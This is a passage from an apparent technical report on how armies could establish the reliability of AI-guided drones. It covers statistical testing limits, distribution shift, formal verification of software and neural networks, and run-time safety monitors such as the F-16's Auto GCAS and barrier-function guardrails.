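Testing on photographs is cheaper still, but each photograph tests only one of the many judgments the network makes during a flight. Suppose a typical flight passes 20 civilian vehicles and the network judges each independently. To keep wrong attacks below one in 1,000 flights, the network must mistake fewer than about one in 20,000 civilian vehicles for a target. To show that it does, testers need it to classify about 60,000 pictures, each of a different civilian vehicle, without a mistake.

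### Failure rates too low to test

Testing takes impractically long when the requirement is much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software, such as aircraft flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

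Some engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by recording how fast a program improved as they removed its bugs and then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a curve and found that, if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

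*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion in the same year, after examining testing along with other grounds for confidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but the claims often still fell short of real requirements by several orders of magnitude.

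Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and thought it still held, but they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it and the money available. Where the evidence falls short, they saw three options: deploy the system with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early years. They wanted decision-makers to treat the last as an open choice about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

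An army that accepts one wrong attack in 1,000 uses is choosing to accept about ten in 10,000 uses from a drone that just meets that limit. To expect fewer than one in those 10,000 uses, it would need 30,000 trials without a wrong attack, and it would have to repeat them for every weapon it buys.

Driverless cars fall between the drone and the airliner. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. On Kalra and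 Paddock's assumptions, about 96 people would die during that test.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the smaller figure of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

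The evidence is much better for more common events. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers have 3.77 on comparable streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund, independently checked about 50 million of those miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reports that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their rate of crashes of all kinds was 68 per cent lower overall but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the institute had relatively few miles to analyse.

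Waymo collected most of these miles while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were ready. It describes the data as retrospective and says that it uses a safety case to judge readiness. An army could also field its drone based on other evidence and then count mistakes in service, but those mistakes would be attacks on the wrong objects, soldiers would often be unable to check what the drone had hit, and few wars would provide as much data from similar conditions as hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

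### When the trials differ from the war

The trial count depends on assumptions that rarely hold on a proving ground. One is that the trials are independent. Suppose the army flies its 2,995 trials over 30 days, about 100 a day, past the same parked vehicles. If each day's light and dust largely determine whether the network confuses a tractor with an armoured carrier, that day's flights mostly repeat the same test. If they determine it entirely, the army has in effect run only 30 trials and can claim only an error rate below 9.5 per cent. The effective number of trials lies somewhere between 30 and 2,995, and the testers would have to study how closely results from the same day agree to estimate it.

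The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the uses. This is how distribution shift enters the statistics. Suppose the drone attacks a wrong object in 0.1 per cent of uses in familiar conditions and in 20 per cent of uses in novel ones, and that 5 per cent of its uses in war are novel. Its overall rate is then

(0.95 × 0.1 per cent) + (0.05 × 20 per cent) = 0.095 per cent + 1 per cent ≈ 1.1 per cent.

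That is about eleven times the rate in familiar conditions, and more than nine in ten of the wrong attacks come from one use in twenty. Further testing in familiar conditions would hardly help. Even if the developers removed every mistake there, the overall rate would still be 1 per cent. With a 20 per cent failure rate in novel conditions, the army can stay below one in 1,000 only if fewer than one use in 200 is novel. (The 20 per cent is invented. Trials of target recognition, which a later section covers, give measured drops in accuracy.)

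The statistics would work if the testers could sample the novel conditions too. If 5 per cent of the trials, about 150 flights, took place in those conditions, the drone would attack a wrong object about 30 times and nobody would approve it. But testers can include only conditions they know about and can arrange, and they have no sound way to estimate how often other conditions will occur.

In war, an enemy also chooses many of the conditions. Other road users seldom try to make a Waymo car crash, but enemy soldiers who discover that the drone attacks tarpaulins stretched over wooden frames will put up as many as they can. If that raises the share of novel conditions from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall failure rate in the example rises from 1.1 to about 10 per cent, even though the drone hasn't changed. A failure rate measured in peacetime depends on the conditions at the time, and the enemy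 can change some of those conditions.

The last assumption is that the system stays the same. If the drone attacks a tractor on its 2,000th flight, the army can leave the network alone and continue testing to a total of about 4,740 flights, provided that it had planned for one failure. Or it can retrain the network to recognise tractors, which will probably make the drone safer, but the new network will not have been tested on any flights.

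Even retraining on the same photographs can produce a different network, because training usually involves some randomness. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing therefore tells testers to account for this variation, and it requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model. An army that retrained its network every month and wanted full statistical evidence each time would need about 36,000 clean flights a year. The 30-day target for adopting frontier models would require about 100 clean trials a day.

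Civilian engineers have the same problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that each software update or change in a driverless car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience with the car. The 271 million miles that Waymo reports were presumably driven by many versions of its software, each covering far less than that total.

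An update need not make all the old evidence worthless. If engineers change only how the drone reports its battery charge, the earlier flights are still good evidence about target recognition. After retraining, testers can rerun the old photographs to see whether the new network has become worse at anything. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force to evaluate each retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. It also noted that commercial tools for this often assume a constant, fast data link, which forward units will often lack, so some units may have to retrain and retest in the field. If ten units each retrain their own drones, the army will have ten different networks, each with roughly a tenth of the evidence.

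### Making fewer trials go further

One way to improve on repeating ordinary flights is to choose combinations of conditions systematically. Suppose the army identifies ten factors that might affect the drone (light, season, dust, height, type of target and so on) and divides each into five levels. There are 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 9.8 million, which is far too many to fly. But if a mistake depends on only two factors, as when snow coincides with a low sun, testers need only include every pair of levels from two different factors in at least one flight. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each flight covers 45 of them, so the minimum is 25 flights, and a good design needs a few dozen.

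The Department of Defense lists this method, combinatorial testing, among those its testers should draw on. It is an efficient way to look for faults, but it does not yield a failure rate. A design of 40 flights tries most pairs only once or twice, and a neural network can recognise a carrier in one snowy picture and miss it in the next. The 40 flights are not a random sample of uses in war, and even if they were, 40 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent.

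The design can also miss mistakes that happen only when three factors combine, such as snow, a low sun and a camouflage net. There are 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 flights cover at most 4,800 of them. If the testers didn't think of camouflage nets as a factor, the design won't include them.

A Bayesian analysis addresses a different weakness of the trial count, which leaves out what the army knew beforehand. The testers start with a prior, which states how probable they consider each possible failure rate, and update it with the results. This gives the probability that the rate is below one in 1,000, which is what most commanders think "confidence" means.

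How many trials this saves depends on the prior. If the testers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean trials to be 95 per cent sure, which saves one trial. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin defended the older calculations on the same mailing list with this kind of result in mind. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) did not consider Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic outdated and expected a Bayesian framework to give similar results.

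Actual evidence from earlier flights can substantially reduce the number of new ones needed. If the army has already made 2,000 clean flights with the previous version of the network and counts them in full, it needs only 994 more. If it counts each old flight as a quarter of a new one, it needs 2,494. The army can't use the statistics to determine whether a quarter is right, because that depends on how much the retraining changed. People who want the drone soon will be tempted to set the figure too high.

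The prior has the largest effect when engineers think a component may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that a component is fault-free more than evidence for any particular failure rate. Nobody could reasonably believe that the network that recognises targets is fault-free, but an engineer might believe it of the short hand-written program that keeps the drone within its area. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the program is fault-free and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If she assumes that a faulty version is equally likely to have any failure rate, she needs two clean trials, because such a version would probably fail very soon. If she assumes that a faulty version would fail only just more than once in 1,000 uses, she needs 747. An army that uses Bayesian methods should therefore disclose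 the prior with the result, at least to the officials who sign, and repeat the calculation with a less favourable prior.

Simulation could reduce live testing the most, since a computer can run a million virtual battles without flying the real drone. If the simulated drone makes no mistakes in a million independent runs, the formula gives a failure rate below about three in a million. That figure applies to the simulated drone in the simulated battles. If the army is only 90 per cent sure that the simulator reproduces what matters, and has no other evidence of how the drone would perform if the simulator is wrong, another million runs will not raise its guaranteed confidence in the real drone's reliability above 90 per cent.

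Littlewood and Strigini had seen this happen with ordinary software. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts were no longer about the number of tests but about whether the test set-up was trustworthy and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if each answer was correct, made mistakes. In a simulation of the drone, the oracle usually has a correct record of which virtual objects are carriers, because somebody put them there. As with synthetic test pictures, it is harder to know whether the virtual scene would affect the camera as a real one does.

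The National Academies committee nevertheless urged the Air Force to invest in synthetic data and digital twins, detailed computer models of particular physical systems. It described how developers of driverless cars simulate rare situations that they know of in advance or that their cars have already met on the road. Such simulation is valuable for quickly testing a retrained network against known dangers, but it does not cover an enemy's new decoy that developers have neither anticipated nor observed.

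American policy has been slow to adopt even the well-understood uses. The Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's testing policies in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). It found that the policies for programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out repeated testing during development and the use of digital twins. In November 2025, after the office had sent its draft to the Pentagon, the defence secretary ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight.

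Testers still need real flights to validate a simulator. They might fly the drone 200 times, simulate the same 200 flights and compare the results. If the real drone attacks a wrong object once in 1,000 uses, there is an 82 per cent chance that the 200 flights will include no such attack, so the testers will probably have no real mistake to compare with the simulated ones. They can compare more common results, such as the distance at which the camera first detects a carrier or how often the network confuses two types of lorry. To draw conclusions about wrong attacks from these comparisons, they have to assume that a simulator that is accurate about common events is also accurate about rare ones.

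## What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers a whole set of inputs at once. Engineers state a property the system must have, build a mathematical model of the system, and try to prove that no allowed input makes the model violate the property. If the property is false, the attempt often produces a counterexample, an input that violates it.

The hand-written program that keeps the drone within its area suits this method. Suppose the boundary lies 10,000 metres from the launch point and the drone flies at no more than 30 metres per second. Once a second, the program reads the drone's distance from the launch point and halts the drone if another 30 metres would take it past the boundary. The army wants to prove that the drone never crosses the boundary.

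The drone starts inside the boundary because its distance from the launch point is zero. Suppose it is inside at some reading. If flying another 30 metres in any direction would keep it inside, it will still be inside at the next reading, one second later. If not, the program halts it where it is, so it also stays inside. The same argument then applies to each later reading. This proof by induction covers every possible route without any test flights.

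The proof assumes that the drone never exceeds 30 metres per second, can halt at once and has a correct distance reading. If a tailwind pushes the drone to 40 metres per second, it can pass the check at 9,965 metres and reach 10,005 metres a second later. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the drone's speed no longer holds.

### The helicopter and the red team

In the 2010s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense, applied such methods to real aircraft. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) set out to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional hackers first attacked an ordinary quadcopter. With six weeks' access to the source code, the team learned to crash the operator's computer,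 make the quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, and fly it themselves.

The researchers then replaced most of the software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved three properties of the whole system. First, the software never misuses memory, which rules out a large family of attacks. Second, it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. Third, every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors. This third property does not help against jamming, because a jammed message never reaches the quadcopter. The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in.

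The researchers next worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. They could not rewrite all of its software, so they used seL4, a small operating-system core, to divide its mission computer into two partitions. Earlier proofs had shown that seL4's code matches its specification and that it can stop programs in one partition from interfering with those in another. The researchers put the security-critical code in one partition and Linux, with unverified software, in the other. This time they gave the red team full control of the Linux partition from the start. The red team could not get out of it or disturb the flight, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In a similar test on the quadcopter in mid-air, the attackers destroyed the camera software and the aircraft kept flying.

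The helicopter later received two more programs, one to keep it inside a set area and one to determine whether it was on the ground, and the researchers proved both correct. Malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic or hidden in a camera could not take the helicopter outside that area.

The red team's failures are good evidence, but only within the limits the programme set. The attackers could not touch the aircraft, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues stress that results hold only if the assumptions do, and cite CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, as an example. Random testing still found faults in a part of CompCert the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware.

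Designing and writing seL4's 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, and proving them correct took eleven more. Because proof takes so much labor, Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to verify only the parts on which the rest depends. Fisher recounts in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress later directed the Department of Defense to study the HACMS methods.

The proof did not cover the aircraft's camera software, which the aircraft could do without. The armed drone, however, needs its camera software to choose targets. A verified partition would stop a deceived network from taking over the autopilot, but the network could still select a school bus inside the permitted area as a target, and the verified software would carry out the attack correctly.

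### Verifying a small neural network

Engineers can also apply proof to the network itself, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property to prove is that f(x) is never negative. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates the range of each part and combines the ranges. The first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The input to the second lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the largest second output from the smallest first output gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and subtracting the smallest second output from the largest first output gives 1 − 0 = 1. The calculated range is therefore −0.5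 to 1, which leaves open whether f can be negative.

It can't. To reach −0.5, the first ReLU would need x = 0 while the second needed x = 1. Interval arithmetic loses track of the fact that both receive the same x. The remedy is to split the problem where the second ReLU switches on:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

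Neither case allows a negative value, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the property had been that f never exceeds 0.4, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.45.

One split was enough here because x is never negative, so the first ReLU never switches off. In general, any ReLU may be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases, and n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one at a time. Practical methods depend on establishing early that most ReLUs can take only one state in the case at hand.

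### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, became the standard example. Its developers wanted to replace a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that needed under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

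*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that puts off splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property and temporarily lets some ReLUs have inconsistent values. It repairs these one by one, and splits only on a ReLU it has repaired repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The algorithm proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a different property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on four more. The paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

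Progress since then has been rapid. Researchers have held a yearly competition for verification programs since 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes for each. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between the 24 sets of questions, of which these are six:

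| Network's task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, large network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, small transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

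The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters (weights) as an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. But transformers, the design behind language models, remained difficult even at a tiny size. The overall 94 per cent does not give the chance of success on a military network. Nearly a third of the questions concern the very small sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91 per cent. The competing teams also voted on which sets to include in the main track, although the designers of several sets had removed the easiest questions.

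Verification programs are sometimes wrong themselves. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen programs for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner's only penalty came on a set in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. On the small transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose faulty verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to produce the program that came second overall in two months. It settled 3,108 questions without a penalty.

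An army that relied on such a program would want a separate check of its answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require programs to output a proof that other software can inspect.

### Writing down the property

The army can write "stay above 120 metres" as an inequality, h ≥ 120, where h is the height in metres. It can state the ACAS Xu properties in much the same way, because the networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But "attack only combatants" has no agreed formal statement in terms of pixels. To write one, engineers would need a rule that determined, for every possible image, whether it showed a combatant. If they had that rule, they could program it into the drone instead of training a network. Better cameras would not solve this, because a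 person's legal status can depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether he has surrendered.

Researchers usually prove something much narrower about image networks. They take a photograph with a known label and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer, a property called local robustness. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks that a competitor trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using a method meant to make such proofs easier. One network classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network of the same design that had to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

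Each of these proofs covers only small changes to one photograph. Snow changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels, so a proof about the drone's summer photographs does not extend to winter. Local robustness also doesn't make a network correct, since a network that called every object an armoured carrier would be perfectly robust.

Some researchers have tried to prove properties about changes in the scene instead of changes to pixels. In one set of questions from the competition, the property is that a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the drone covers in less than a millionth of a second at 30 metres per second.

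A more ambitious set joins two networks together. The first generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and four more numbers control the surroundings. The second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Engineers can write this property down because it now concerns only five numbers. Of the 21 questions, the winner proved the property for eight and found counterexamples for twelve.

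The army could try the same with a network that draws carriers and lorries. It would then have a proof about every picture the network can draw from the allowed numbers, a far larger set than any test collection. But, as with simulation, the proof could not show that those pictures include what the drone will see in war.

A property that engineers can write down may still be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues checked whether the ACAS Xu networks would ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks did, but the behaviour was judged acceptable on reflection because the networks are designed to strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The check usefully revealed a mistake in the engineers' expectations, but recognising it required people who understood collision avoidance well.

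### Whether proof will decide the arms race

Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who had both worked on technology security at the White House, made the strongest claims for proof in Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025). They argued that no amount of simulation or red-teaming can secure AI weapons against an enemy who looks for blind spots. They wrote that a system with a proof will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". They cited HACMS as evidence that complete confidence in software is possible.

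A proof can cover inputs nobody has imagined. The proof about the drone's boundary covers routes that no tester would think of flying, and the HACMS proofs covered malformed messages that no hacker had written. For properties like these, a proof is far stronger evidence than thousands of trials without a failure.

The claim fails for conditions that the model leaves out. A proof can cover routes that nobody imagined, but it accounts for a tailwind only if someone thought to include it in the model. The same difficulty arises in Rajan and Ring's own example, an air-defence system near Taiwan that has seconds to classify an incoming missile while China corrupts its sensor data. A proof could establish that an attacker cannot break into the software that carries the data. But it could not establish that a radar echo came from a missile rather than a decoy unless the model correctly described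 how both appear to the sensor.

HACMS also gives less support to the argument than Rajan and Ring suggest. The researchers proved properties of conventional software, and the red team worked for limited periods under rules that excluded physical attacks. Those results don't show whether a neural network can tell a missile from a decoy. The ability to "scrutinize every line of code", which Rajan and Ring see as a Chinese advantage, also helps little with a network whose behaviour depends on millions of learned weights.

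They also want proof for systems that learn and adapt in use. A proof about a network holds for one set of weights and no longer applies when training changes them. Proof may still have an advantage over flight trials here, because after a monthly update the army could rerun an automatic verifier on the new network overnight, whereas repeating the full flight trials would take months. The rerun would be useful for whatever properties the army had managed to write down.

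In the drone's assurance case, proof could therefore best support the sub-claim about limits, because the code is short and the property is clear. It could add a little support to the sub-claim about recognition by showing that slight changes in brightness do not alter the system's answers on known photographs. For the sub-claim about deception, it could show that particular small changes to those photographs would not fool the system, but it could not show the same for a new decoy. Engineers usually respond by putting a verified monitor around an unverified controller, which protects the limits they can state.

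### DARPA's search for broader guarantees

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme sought continuing assurance for vehicles and other machines with learned components by combining verification during design with monitoring in operation. A later programme, AI Quantified, addresses generative AI. In announcing it, DARPA (2024) pointed out that a chatbot may give a completely different answer if someone slightly rewords a question. A good score on a set of questions therefore does not guarantee good answers to similar ones.

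The programme aims for a different kind of result than the ACAS Xu proofs provide. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, researchers will test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee when an AI system will show a capability, when it will not, and why. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* explains that one group of teams works on the theory and another on ways to evaluate it on actual models.

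The contractors' public output so far includes tools for that second task. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract under which the software company is building an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET and leading the programme's testing. Such a toolkit can help researchers test whether a theory correctly predicts a model's behaviour. The guarantee would have to come from the theory, and DARPA still presents that as a hypothesis.

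## Run-time safeguards and flight trials

The army cannot prove that a neural network will always steer the drone sensibly, but it can limit the consequences when the network steers badly. *Run-time assurance* uses a simpler, verified monitor that overrides an unverified controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. The controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.

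### How a monitor decides when to take over

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions of the method. In a common one, the drone's computer repeats these steps many times a minute:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as flying on at full speed.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would put the drone a moment later.
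3. From there, the monitor simulates a simple backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt.
4. If the backup would keep the drone within its limits and end in a state where it can safely remain, the monitor lets the proposed action through.
5. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action and the backup takes over.

Engineers call this arrangement, in which a monitor switches between two controllers, the Simplex architecture.

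The monitor has to simulate the backup because a vehicle can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. The monitor must therefore act some way before the limit, while the backup can still keep the vehicle within it.

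As in the proof about the drone's boundary, a drone that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the monitor blocks any action that would make recovery impossible. This argument does not depend on how the network chooses its actions, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the network.

Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify the backup. Some rely on a manoeuvre they have checked thoroughly in advance. Others let an unverified program generate backups, since the monitor simulates each one before accepting it. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the drone follows the last one that passed the simulation.

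### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, with its wings level. The backup is a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels about one of those five, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. If the path is an arc of a circle, its radius is

r = v² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres.

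The aircraft is level once it has turned through 45 degrees, and by then it has lost

r × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 1,020 × 0.293 ≈ 300 metres.

It was descending at 200 × sin 45° ≈ 141 metres per second, so a delay of half a second before the pull-up begins costs another 70 metres. The monitor must therefore act above about 370 metres. (The circular arc overstates the loss by about 10 metres, because gravity opposes the lift slightly less in the dive than in level flight.)

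The height at which the monitor must act depends heavily on what the engineers assume. At 250 metres per second it must act above about 555 metres, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. If the aircraft is damaged and can pull only 4 g, the figure at the original speed is about 470 metres, and a monitor that acts at 370 metres will be too late to prevent a crash. Engineers who can't rule out such damage have to set the monitor to act at 470 metres every time, which is 100 metres higher than an undamaged aircraft needs.

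### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g.

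In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because the system would protect nobody if pilots switched it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds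 before the last possible moment. In the dive above, 1.5 seconds is about 210 metres of height, so the system should act between 580 and 370 metres. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins and less protection.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019. An Air Education and Training Command photograph shows a technician working on F-16 components for it in March 2026.

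According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, 75 per cent of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Its saves are unusually direct evidence that it works, because they happened in real emergencies during ordinary service. But they cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure without a count of the times the system failed.

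Some of this evidence carries over to aircraft flown by AI, because the calculation is the same whether a pilot or a network put the aircraft into the dive. But the demands on the monitor could be very different, because pilots seldom pass out, while a network that had learnt to gain an advantage by flying low might push the monitor to its limit on every flight.

### Barrier functions and gradual control

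Switching from full speed to full braking can wear out equipment and disrupt a mission. A *barrier function* allows a more gradual response. It is a formula whose value is positive while the system can still recover, zero at the last moment when recovery is possible, and negative after that.

Suppose the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so that it needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. When it flies towards the boundary at speed v and is d metres away, a suitable barrier function is

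h = d − v² / (2 × 5),

which is the distance it has to spare after braking. The safeguard might then require that h never shrink by more than half its current value per second. At 30 metres per second, this has the following effects:

- At 150 metres from the boundary, h is 60. It may shrink by 30 metres per second, so the drone can hold its speed.
- At 120 metres, h is 30, and the drone must brake at half strength.
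- At 90 metres, h is 0, and the drone must brake as hard as it can.

The drone's maximum allowed speed toward the boundary falls as it gets closer. If the formula describes the drone correctly, h never falls below zero and the drone never crosses the boundary. The safeguard does not change the network's commands when the drone is far from the boundary.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe to be the first use of this method on a full-size aeroplane. They tested it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by AI. In September 2024 they completed 14 tests in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

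Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup command to make a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup still works. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another test, he tried for about 25 seconds to bank into forbidden airspace, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to the boundary.

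Guardrails did less well at limiting the forces on the pilot. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved less simply than the model assumed. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind, and the mathematical guarantee applies only to the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently while the pilot kept pushing. Singletary and colleagues chose not to reduce the bouncing by taking more control away from him.

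Engineers disagree about which kind of safeguard is best. Unlike many barrier-function systems, Guardrails does not solve an optimisation problem in flight, so it needs little computing power. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes blended control as hard to verify because authority passes continuously from one controller to the other. It favours Simplex for systems with small computers and little time to react.

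The September 2024 flights also don't show how well the method works when AI is flying the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62A and a barrier-function safeguard took evasive action to avoid another aircraft.

### AI at the controls of a fighter

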